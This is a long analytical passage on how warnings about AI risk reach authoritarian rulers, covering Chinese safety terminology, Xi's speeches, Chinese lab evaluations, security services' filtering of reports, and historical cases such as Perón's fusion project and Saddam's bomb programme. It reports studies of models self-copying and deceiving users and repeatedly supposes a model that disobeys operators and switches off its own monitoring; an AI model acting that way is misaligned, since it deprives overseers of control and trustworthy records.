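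Claims about what a model can do also lose qualifiers as officials pass them up to the ruler. A report that a model found a flaw in a bank's software after 40 attempts may reach him without the number of attempts. But the flaw exists, and he can ask someone to show it to him.

Shortening a memo can also make a danger look bigger. A rival of the lab could cut the researcher's memo to "The model disobeyed its operators and switched off its own monitoring", leaving out that this happened in one run out of 100. Neither shortened version would help the ruler decide whether 1,000 more runs were worth the delay, which was the only decision the researcher had asked for.

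### What "anquan" can mean

The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means security. Sheehan explains that only context shows which sense a writer intends, and often even context doesn't. The word can cover the risk that an AI system escapes human control, that hackers break into a database, or that a chatbot discusses a forbidden political subject.

China's first rules on algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. According to Sheehan, these were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights. In July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice *anquan* still meant security and control of information. So a ruler who reads that a model passed its *anquan* tests may be learning that it avoids forbidden subjects, even if the engineer who ran the tests and the official who reported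 them are both telling the truth.

The two senses can conflict. Colville describes a January 2026 paper in which researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, as realistic examples of AI deception to test methods of detecting it. They chose these because the models had learned facts about censored subjects but steered users towards the official account without telling them. A regulator checking political content would count this behaviour as *anquan*, while a researcher worried about models that mislead people would count it as a fault.

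The word "controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentaries from Stanford, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati writes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A scientist could ask for controllable AI and a minister could agree, thinking he meant AI that runs on Chinese chips.

The Chinese term for "loss of control," *shikong*, can also describe a skidding car or an unruly crowd. The leader of a one-party state might hear it as a warning about unrest, although there is no public record of one doing so. The regulator itself uses the term in more than one sense. The Carnegie Endowment found that the second version of the regulator's AI safety framework, from September 2025, applied it to dangerous knowledge and capabilities falling into the wrong hands. A leader who misunderstood the term would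 probably order stricter censorship or tighter secrecy. A lab could quickly do either and report success without solving the original problem.

But the ambiguity also helps people raise new worries, because officials already include *anquan* in every plan. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, a description that both censors and scientists who fear human extinction could accept.

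### How Chinese scientists got a hearing

Several scientists and advisers spent years warning Chinese leaders about abstract AI dangers, and the leaders adopted some of the language of these warnings, so it is possible to explain such dangers to a ruler.

Gao Wen, who runs a large AI lab, was among the earliest to warn of such dangers. In 2018 he led the first study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials. Three years later he co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". It is not known whether he has said this to the Politburo.

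According to Sheehan, senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less eager to shape public debate. A professor on such a body can therefore reach a ministry without going through a lab head with a product to protect. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that many of the best-connected academics are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

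In September 2021, an expert committee at the science ministry, chaired by Tsinghua technology policy professor Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi Jinping used almost the same words in October 2023, when he launched his Global AI Governance Initiative. This is the clearest public sign of an idea moving from experts to the ruler, although Xi's speechwriters could have found the phrase elsewhere. The phrase was easy to pass on because it was short and contained no criticism of anyone.

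Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. Many founders of Chinese AI companies studied in his undergraduate programme. He has mentioned the dangers of AI in talks since about 2020, and at the Shanghai conference in July 2024 he said of powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. The letter doesn't show that Xi shares his fears, but Yao has kept his standing while talking openly about human extinction.

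Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, knew how to present the subject to diplomats. Her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks on AI with American think tanks, and in 2019 she led work on principles that called for AI to be *anquan* and controllable. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a safety institute in Beijing. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

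Events abroad helped scientists explain these dangers. ChatGPT made powerful AI easier to imagine, and in November 2023 Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sheehan points out that Beijing had reasons besides safety to go, since Chinese officials worry that other countries will write the rules without them. Either way, the government now needed people who could talk about the dangers of AI.

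### From a party decision to Xi's speech

In July 2024 the party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision included a plan to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The plan appears in the section on national security, alongside measures on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. AI-generated content is covered in a different section. Sheehan infers from this that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship.

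The decision did not define the danger, and official commentators still disagreed about what it meant. The explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of control. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, emphasized preventing risks in advance, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

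According to Singer and colleagues, several groups then seemed to be bidding to become China's national AI safety institute, opening institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and setting up websites that claimed the role. Warning about AI could now bring status, just as announcing a breakthrough could. That made warnings more likely to reach China's leaders, but it also gave people a reason to exaggerate them.

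The Chinese government avoided choosing one of the competing institutions. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at a summit in Paris as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu Ying called it China's equivalent of the British and American institutes. But Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, while the Chinese association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and it showed few signs of testing Chinese models.

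At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Chinese Communist Party's top seven leaders, compared AI to a car on a motorway, which can't safely accelerate unless its brakes work, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. He also called reckless competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people ignore. The comparison with brakes is simple to understand, but it makes the problem sound easier than it is, because a driver can test his brakes before he sets off and nobody has an equally reliable test for an advanced AI.

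Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that on 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI in seven years, at which Xi spoke. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues think the Tsinghua group may have influenced Xi's thinking, but don't claim to have proof.

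Xi went further in 2026, telling scientists on 8 July that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) detected a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On 17 July he opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) calls the opening speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI so far.

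Xi's speech at WAIC 2026 contained his first known use of *shikong* ("loss of control") specifically for AI, according to Arcesati. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also spoke of "inherent" risks, which may mean faults in the models, and "secondary" risks that come from using them. Paul Triolo, an analyst who attended the conference, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that he could have written Xi's remarks on safety.

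Xi Jinping has heard of the risk of losing control of AI, which is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that AI's dangers are too abstract for a ruler to grasp. But it took years, and the efforts of some of China's most eminent people, for even a general warning to reach him.

### What state-backed labs have found

Some Chinese institutions have published specific and uncomfortable results. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, reported that two freely available models, one from the American company Meta and one from Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in at least half of the test runs. Scientists disagree about how much this matters, because a model can copy itself in a test that allows it much more easily than it can escape from a well-guarded computer.

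The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both builds and tests models, published a broader study in July 2025 that sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of danger, including deception and self-copying. No model reached a red zone, though some reasoning models were yellow for deception or self-copying. Colours are a sensible way to explain technical dangers to officials, but someone writing a one-page briefing could easily report only that no model crossed a red line and leave out the yellow results.

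A state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That may be a fair judgement, but a leader who sees only the ranking won't know that it depends on a forecast and should change if the forecast does. The same think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

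The trend since then looks worse. Concordia AI runs its own tests on models from leading developers in China and abroad. It reported, according to the headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 while safety from loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. In September it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

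These findings show that Chinese researchers can publish bad news about Chinese models. But Fudan didn't build the models it tested, and it had no launch to delay. The Shanghai laboratory has more of a conflict of interest, because it develops models that compete with the ones it might judge. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Concordia AI similarly complains in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that developers publish assessments of their own models, but nobody independent verifies them.

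### Do they mean it?

Foreign observers disagree about whether these Chinese warnings express real concern or are made because they suit the party and its foreign audience. The scientists' motives could easily differ from the leaders'.

The scientists seem sincere. Gao and Yao raised the subject before Xi adopted it, when they had little obvious reason to expect a reward. Yao's language is much starker than any party document. Yao and Xue have also continued this work abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists both on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety research.

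Zeng Yi and Xue do choose their words to suit the party. In January 2026 Zeng told the *People's Daily* that current safety methods would probably fail with an AI much cleverer than humans and that countries should slow the race to build one. He then recommended Xi's governance initiative as the way to do it. Two weeks earlier the paper had quoted Xue repeating the party's phrase about "people-centered" AI and naming international channels the party approves of. Colville takes this as a sign that both men are aligned with the party's plan for an international system centred on China.

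That may be right, but it is only weak evidence against their sincerity. A scientist who wants the *People's Daily* to print his warning has to write it in terms the paper will accept. Zeng's call to slow down is better evidence of sincerity, because it fits poorly with the government's wish for AI to drive economic growth. But the country that is behind loses least from a slower race, so Beijing may have minded the call less than it seems.

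The leaders' motives are harder to judge. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's website seemed to exist only in English. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) interprets the Shanghai gathering similarly. China used the gathering to launch an international AI organisation with 29 founding members. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, argues that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, Beijing gains more from showing foreigners that it shares their worries.

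But the 2024 party decision was aimed mainly at Chinese officials and sets out what they should work on. Xi also spoke to Chinese scientists about the dangers on 8 July, and at a Politburo session in January he raised loss of control in connection with future technologies. He had little reason to do either if he only wanted to impress foreigners.

One way to test the leaders' concern is to see what they are willing to give up for it. Graylin found that leading Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of following rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. At the same conference, Triolo saw a "major evolution" in thinking. Both may be correct, since Graylin was describing labs and regulators, and Triolo mostly safety institutes. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek,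 one of the signatories, was missing from a second round in July 2025.

The strongest evidence would be the Chinese government holding back a valuable model because it had disobeyed its operators in tests, but no such case seems to be public. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on exports of China's most advanced models, but Arcesati can't tell whether the officials fear the models themselves or leaks of Chinese know-how.

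The leaders may also sincerely worry about something different. The day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay on keeping AI under human control. According to Arcesati, the essay's idea of control included preserving people's own judgement and power. That is a reasonable concern, but a leader who had it in mind could read a report on a model that switched off its own log and not see what that had to do with losing control.

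## What security officials gain from the reports they pass on

A security officer who read that a model had switched off its own log would probably ask who had tampered with it, because his job is to find enemies. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies*, a commentary on Russian intelligence, explains that the country's "special services" exist first to protect the regime and only second to learn about the outside world. A ruler who feels threatened by foreigners or disloyal subjects gives the people who protect him more money and more of his time.

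The security official shares only some of the scientist's incentives. He gains little from a breakthrough unless his service paid for it or uses it, so he has less reason to exaggerate one. But he suffers if a programme he was guarding fails, because the ruler will ask why he didn't see it coming. Failing to stop a saboteur is as embarrassing as an accident, but arresting one counts as a success, so he has a reason to prefer sabotage as the explanation for a failure if he can name a culprit.

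A security official may learn of a lab's problems because he filters what reaches the ruler, because his service pays for the research, or because he investigates the researchers. What he does with the bad news depends on his role.

### What Putin heard about Ukraine

No public document shows what a security service has told a ruler about AI. The best evidence of how a security service filters what it reports comes from the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

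The FSB, Russia's main security service, also spies on the former Soviet states through its Fifth Service. In July 2021 it seems to have received orders to plan an occupation of Ukraine, according to Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*. They write that its Ukraine section grew from about two dozen people to more than 200. Miller and Belton (2022), in the Washington Post investigation *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, write that it grew from 30 people to as many as 160. An officer who reported that the plan would fail would have been arguing against his own unit's expansion.

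The FSB also commissioned opinion polls in Ukraine, and RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* describes the results from February 2022. Only 27 per cent of respondents trusted the president, and 40 per cent said they would not defend the country. But 68 per cent trusted the army, and 51 per cent thought it could repel an invasion. Miller and Belton write that the FSB's polls showed large parts of the population ready to resist, but that the service still told the Kremlin Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. According to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation, a Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight and the rest would support or tolerate a takeover.

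Some people don't know what they would do and others exaggerate their courage to a pollster, so the polls don't show that 60 per cent would have fought. Still, whoever estimated 10 per cent had either discounted such polls heavily or not used them.

Most of this evidence comes through Ukrainian security agencies, which have an interest in making the FSB look foolish. Western officials corroborated key details for the Post, and the RUSI analysts saw the survey documents themselves, but nobody has published the memos that reached Putin.

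The usual explanation for the FSB's poor intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine is that the agency feared Putin or wanted to please him. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, which reported that officers in the FSB's Fifth Service were known for "selling air" instead of reliable information. In the English version published by the Pulitzer Center, an anonymous source calls Putin "the most uninformed person" who could have made the decision to invade. The Conversation argues that Sergei Beseda, who had run the Fifth Service since 2009, probably knew what Putin wanted to hear.

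But people with nothing to fear from Putin made a similar mistake. The CIA and MI6 also expected a quick Russian victory. RUSI's analysts, writing as the invasion began, thought polls showed that many people in southern and eastern Ukraine might comply with an occupation. Flattery can't explain those mistakes, so it may not explain all of the FSB's errors.

Some bad news also seems to have reached Putin. Watling and colleagues write that senior intelligence officials recommended waiting until the summer of 2022 because the conditions for success weren't in place. The head of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, asked Putin directly for the delay and was refused, according to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*. Asking for more time is a mild form of bad news, because it accepts the plan. But the request shows that a security chief could tell Putin something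 he didn't want to hear.

Watling and colleagues conclude that the services had orders to prepare an occupation by a certain date, not to judge whether it would work. Only a handful of officials knew of the plan until a couple of weeks before the invasion. Putin hid it from most of his inner circle, so many of the people best placed to find its faults didn't know it existed.

Russia's several intelligence services compete to guess what Putin wants rather than correcting one another, according to Watling and colleagues. Money and attention go to whichever service comes closest and succeeds. The services over-report their successes and, when something fails, exaggerate the scale of the enemy's efforts.

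Accounts differ on whether Beseda was punished for the failure. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says he spent time in Moscow's Lefortovo prison in 2022, while Reuters says his position looked precarious but he kept his post. Either way, he led the Fifth Service until 2024, then became an adviser to the head of the FSB, and represented Russia in talks with the United States in 2025. Other officials might reasonably conclude that they could be forgiven for a mistaken report that reassured the ruler.

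A service that passed on news about AI would have similar reasons to be selective. It would risk little by warning about an American model, and it might get money for defences. In November 2021 Putin told the CIA's director that his agencies had informed him of an American warship over the Black Sea horizon whose missiles could reach him within minutes. The warning may have been accurate, but a service also gains from reporting that kind of danger. A fault in the software the service uses to search intercepted messages would be much less welcome news. If the fault did visible damage, the service would be tempted to blame a foreign hacker.

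### Agencies that can read each other's reports

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost argues that whether leaders start international crises that end badly for them depends largely on whether their agencies can check one another. In what he calls an integrated system, defence officials, diplomats and spies deliberate together and challenge each other's advice. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the agencies out of decisions, so they have little reason to gather good information.

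Jost's book classifies the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. According to Mastro's (2025) review, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, countries with integrated systems were more successful at achieving their aims in crises. The design of these institutions was a better predictor of how leaders fared than the type of regime. Mastro reports the direction of this effect but not its size, so it isn't clear how many failures a better design would have prevented.

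The result complicates the hope that an institutionalised autocracy will inform its ruler better than a personalist one. After Mao, China moved away from one-man rule, but Jost found that its leaders still distrusted the bureaucracy and kept the agencies apart. He blames this for misjudgements in the 1979 war with Vietnam and the 2001 crisis over an American spy plane. Even a party with many inspectors can prevent its generals and diplomats from criticising each other's reports.

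Pakistan shows what can happen when a leader depends on one agency's account. In 1999 its elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the Kargil operation against India. According to Jost, no institution could help him evaluate the army's advice. Pakistani leaders had kept their agencies apart because they feared a coup. The central trade-off in Jost's book is that officials who are well informed and in contact with one another can give a leader better advice, but are also better able to embarrass or remove that leader.

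That trade-off also makes the statistics harder to interpret. If insecure leaders choose siloed systems, their crises might go badly because of their insecurity, for example if they need a quick victory. Mastro raises different doubts. Officials often lack good information themselves, and a leader may reject accurate advice because it doesn't fit what he already believes, as may have happened with the SVR's request.

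The mix of advisers also affects leaders' decisions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 Cold War officials. Leaders were more likely to choose conflict the more hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the leaders' own views. Security officials aren't all hawks, but a ruler who discusses AI mainly with them will probably hear more about foreign rivals than about faults in his own systems.

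Nobody has tested Jost's theory on AI. If it applies, the main question is whether the science ministry can read and answer the security service's account of a lab's failure. If only the service briefs the ruler and it blames the failure on a foreign agent, nobody present will ask to check that claim against the lab's log.

### The service as customer

Security services also pay for AI research. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes a project that ran from January 2018 to December 2021 with a budget of 2.94 million yuan. Four founders of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, worked on it. One of them, the Tsinghua professor Li Juanzi, led it with an engineer from the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) and a professor from another university. The project aimed to build AI tools that could analyse social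 media posts, spot important events and map connections between people. The researchers also wanted a database of "China-related key persons", a term they didn't explain.

CGTRI paid for part of the project. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. China's embassy in London called the allegations "baseless". MI5 didn't mention Z.ai, and it isn't clear what the founders knew about the institute.

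Even if MI5 is right, the project is weak evidence that the ministry steers the company. The project's budget was tiny for a firm now worth about $32 billion, and the other funder was the National Natural Science Foundation, which uses peer review. The project's leaders also wrote a 78-page report that journalists found on a government website, which suggests the ministry was not trying hard to hide its involvement.

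A security officer who sponsors research has the same stake in its success as the ministry official who approves a lab's grant. He may be harder to fool, though, because his colleagues will use the resulting tool and complain if it misses people they already know about. They are less likely to notice when it links innocent people to a suspect, since nobody will correct those links. If he classifies the results, outsiders can't find the errors either.

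A sponsor may also regard a dangerous ability as an achievement. Z.ai posted a list of flaws that its models had found in other companies' software, 2,436 of them in products from Microsoft, Intel, Google and other leading Western companies. Garnaut Global, a consultancy run by former Australian and American security officials, said Z.ai had told the companies about only 5 per cent of the flaws. Ten days after posting the list, Z.ai replaced it with a notice that the Chinese government would manage the flaws through several databases, one run by the Ministry of State Security.

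If this account is right, China's spies may learn what Chinese models can do to other people's computers before most of the government does. But a spy agency can use such flaws, so it could present the finding to Xi as a new capability and could easily leave out that the same model might help criminals attack Chinese banks. Nobody outside the government knows whether or how the ministry described the flaws to him.

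### Unrest that didn't happen

Local Chinese officials also report on threats, and increasingly use AI to find them. They have good reason to hide unrest, because protests hurt their chances of promotion. But Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that when Beijing demands vigilance, officials may instead inflate signs of danger to look loyal and hard-working.

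Officials can act on these incentives together by treating unrest that happened separately from unrest they say they prevented. A mayor can report that no protests took place and that he prevented 50. Beijing may eventually hear about a real protest that he left out, but it can't easily check whether a protest he says he prevented was ever likely.

Software makes it easy to report large numbers of suspected threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It would catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct. An official who wants to look careful can report all of these alerts without inventing anything, and the company that sold him the system has no reason to object.

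Anastasopoulos and Lian argue from incentives and don't measure how much officials exaggerate. Their closest case is from Henan province in 2022, where local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Those officials falsified warnings about individuals, but to prevent unrest rather than exaggerate it.

An AI lab's guards could report in the same way. They might say they stopped 300 foreign attacks on the model this year, which sounds impressive but may include every automated probe of the lab's website. The claim also makes the model seem valuable enough to attack.

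### The hypersonics researchers

A security service's investigation can send experts to prison, as it has in Russia. Putin has often boasted of the country's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Between June 2022 and April 2023 the FSB detained Anatoly Maslov, Valery Zvegintsev and Alexander Shiplyuk on suspicion of treason. All three were specialists in hypersonic flight at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, which Shiplyuk directed. Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 years that September.

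In May 2023 colleagues of the three scientists wrote in an open letter that the institute's own experts had repeatedly checked the men's papers and conference talks for restricted information and found none. They said they didn't understand how to go on doing their jobs if ordinary publications could lead to a treason charge, and that good students were already staying away. Putin's spokesman replied that the Kremlin had seen the letter, but that the accusations were very serious and the special services were doing their work.

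The courts heard the cases in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the men gave away anything important. The charges may be justified even if their colleagues believed every word of the letter. But a treason case clearly doesn't hurt the ruler's prestige. It supports his boast by implying that Russia's missile research is good enough for foreign spies to want, whereas an engineer who said that a missile often missed would undermine it.

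The cases also punished scientists for contact with foreigners, which lets outsiders check their work. An AI researcher who saw a model switch off its own log might want to ask colleagues abroad whether their models had done the same. After watching such a trial, she would probably not email them, and fear of blame already keeps her from warning her boss.

The publicly known charges concerned secrets, not sabotage, so the cases don't show that the FSB blames technical failures on traitors. But the way Russian services explained their own failures suggests that it might, and that mistake would be harmful in AI. For example, an investigator might wrongly decide that a contractor tampered with the agent that disobeyed its instructions in 4 of 100 test runs. If he arrested the contractor and the ministry then released the agent without the 1,000 further runs the researcher had asked for, the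 fault would remain, and anyone who mentioned it would seem to be defending a saboteur.

### When only the service is looking

A ruler who keeps his security service away from AI may lose the only organisation that can find out what a lab is hiding and has a reason to report it. Its officers have clearance to enter the lab, they may have informants among the staff, and their careers don't depend on the lab's next grant. Rival labs usually lack access, and the ministry that paid for the work would rather not learn of problems. Stalin's police chief, Lavrenty Beria, could check his bomb physicists' work against stolen American research, which no science official could have done alone.

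The service's warnings will be least reliable about labs that it funds or whose software it uses. It may accuse too many of the others. If ten out of 100 labs are hiding a serious fault, a zealous service might report nine of them and also accuse 27 of the 90 honest labs. A ruler who believed all 36 accusations would punish three innocent labs for every guilty one, but if he ignored them all, he would miss nine real faults.

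The ruler would do better to treat the accusations as a list of labs to inspect. Someone competent could find nine of the ten faults by reading the logs of the 36 accused labs instead of all 100. But that person would need permission to see secret work, and in Russia the FSB vets applicants.

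## Prestige programmes built for a ruler: fusion, bombs and a desert city

Juan Perón funded a secret fusion laboratory for four years before he let competent people inspect it. By then, eighteen months had passed since he told the world that it had succeeded. The project is one of the few prestige programmes with enough surviving evidence to trace a claim from the scientist to the ruler and back. Nobody has published comparable records for an AI programme.

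### Perón and the bottled sun

Perón wanted to make Argentina an industrial and scientific power, and the country was short of energy. He was elected in 1946, so he was not a dictator of Saddam Hussein's kind, but he had purged the universities, and more than 1,000 professors lost their posts or quit. Many of the physicists who could have advised him about atomic power were now his enemies.

In August 1948 a German aircraft designer introduced Perón to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who proposed to release energy by fusing light atoms, as the sun does. Perón later told reporters that Richter had explained all the secrets of nuclear physics to him in half an hour. A letter in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work* (Physics Today) describes Perón as strongly inclined to believe that any German scientist's project would succeed. Perón gave Richter a blank cheque and a laboratory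 on Huemul, an island in an Andean lake.

On 16 February 1951 Richter claimed to have achieved fusion by firing an electric spark through lithium and hydrogen. He judged the temperature from photographs of the light's spectrum, because hot, fast-moving atoms blur its lines. A week later a technician suggested that the photographic plate had probably tilted by accident. Richter refused to repeat the experiment and ordered his staff to dismantle the reactor. It isn't clear whether Perón heard about the technician's doubt before he held a news conference on 24 March. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER in France, Perón promised energy "sold in half-litre bottles, like milk".

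Richter had not achieved fusion. His arc reached 100,000 degrees at most, and fusion needed something like 40 million. His radiation detectors jumped whenever the arc fired. Anyone allowed to run the reactor without fuel could have discovered in an afternoon that they jumped then too, so the discharge itself was probably setting them off.

Perón could have learned the truth from the newspapers, because physicists abroad dismissed the claim within weeks. Hans Thirring in Vienna put the odds at 99 to 1 that the explosion had happened only in the imagination of a crank or a fraud. Several physicists in Argentina had also seen that something was wrong. Some kept their distance, and the astronomer and physicist Enrique Gaviola offered to serve only on Richter's firing squad.

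The warnings Perón acted on came from military men he trusted. In February 1952 his old friend Colonel González, who ran the project's administration, told him he would leave unless Richter did. Perón let González go and replaced him with his own aide, a navy captain named Pedro Iraolagoitía, who soon began to protest too. Perón then appointed a panel made up of the captain, a priest, two engineers and a young physicist, José Balseiro, whom the government called home from his studies in England.

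The panel spent four days on the island in September 1952. Balseiro's report used order-of-magnitude calculations to show that the method couldn't work (Luzuriaga 2005, *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*). Two more physicists read Richter's reply and sided with the panel. When soldiers occupied the site in November, they found that many of the instruments had never been connected.

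This supports part of the earlier argument that a public announcement protects a false claim. Perón took a year and a half to decide to have Richter checked, and lost a friend in the process, although the check itself took four days. But the announcement didn't protect Richter for ever, and Perón chose a competent physicist when he finally wanted an answer.

Perón also seems to have preferred to end the project quietly. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) repeated an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter. But Richter seems to have lived under loose house arrest in Buenos Aires, with an offer of help if he wished to travel. He was briefly jailed for fraud only after a coup removed Perón in 1955.

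Physicists still disagree about whether Richter was a fraud. ITER describes a 2003 exchange in which one physicist defended some of his ideas as new, and another, who had called him an impostor, conceded that he might have been a "scientific nut". The distinction mattered little for Perón, because running the reactor without fuel would have exposed Richter just as quickly whether he was lying or sincerely mistaken.

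The cost is uncertain too. An estimate from the time was 62.5 million pesos, about $15 million. The letter in Physics Today gives $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, so much more that the writer may have used later dollars.

The false claim helped real fusion researchers in other countries get money, even where experts dismissed it. The American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer didn't believe that Richter's device could get hot enough, but the news led him to think about how a magnetic field might hold a gas that was. The publicity helped him get a hearing at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him $50,000. By the autumn of 1953 his machine, the stellarator, was ready for experiments. James Tuck of the Los Alamos laboratory also asked the commission for money, and when it refused he got $50,000 from his own director. British and Soviet researchers, whose governments had shown little interest,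 also found it easier to get funds.

### Saddam's missing kilograms

Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, especially after Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) draws on Iraqi archives and interviews to describe what Saddam heard about them. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, which made the promise easy to make and hard to check.

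Iraq's nuclear weapons programme relied mostly on one method of enriching uranium. It bends a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, and the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, curve slightly more than the heavier ones. In April 1987 the trials were still giving unreliable results, and Jafar Dhia Jafar, the programme's scientific leader, told the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission that they couldn't meet the deadline. In an extract from her book, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes that one commissioner immediately asked whether anyone would report this to Saddam, but nobody did. The discussion went on for hours, and participants remembered it as the most stressful meeting of the programme.

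Jafar had reason to be careful. Around 1980 the regime had detained him for well over a year after he protested at the arrest of a colleague. Still, he told the commission the truth, in more detail than any earlier quarterly report had given. The information went no higher than the commission, where everyone present would have shared the blame.

When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded to the delays by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, though he never carried out the threat. In the autumn of 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having a bomb.

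Imad Khadduri, who coordinated the programme's scientific information, described how a report could mislead without an outright lie. He told the Associated Press (*Ex-bombmakers say they lied to Saddam*) that he was copying Jafar's secret papers in 1991 when he found a 1990 report to Saddam. Its wording could easily have convinced a reader that Iraq had made a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium, when it had made a couple of grams. A bomb needed about 18 kilograms, roughly nine times the larger amount and 9,000 times what Iraq had made.

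Khadduri wrote in 2003 to refute American claims about Iraqi weapons, so he had a motive to make the programme look weak. But international inspectors had already concluded that Iraq never made more than a few grams. Their finding shows how far the report could have misled Saddam, but not what he believed after reading it.

Experts also disagree about how far Iraq was from a bomb. Some Iraqi physicists called the bomb a fantasy. Khadduri thought it was several years away, which is close to Braut-Hegghammer's estimate that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. So the scientists were hiding delays in a project that might well have worked, and a ruler who dismissed it all as bluff would also have been wrong.

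Saddam never really found out, because war and then the inspectors ended the programme first. One Baghdad physicist, who had opposed the regime and had not worked on the bomb, said the demolition "saved their necks", because the bomb scientists could tell Saddam that nothing was left.

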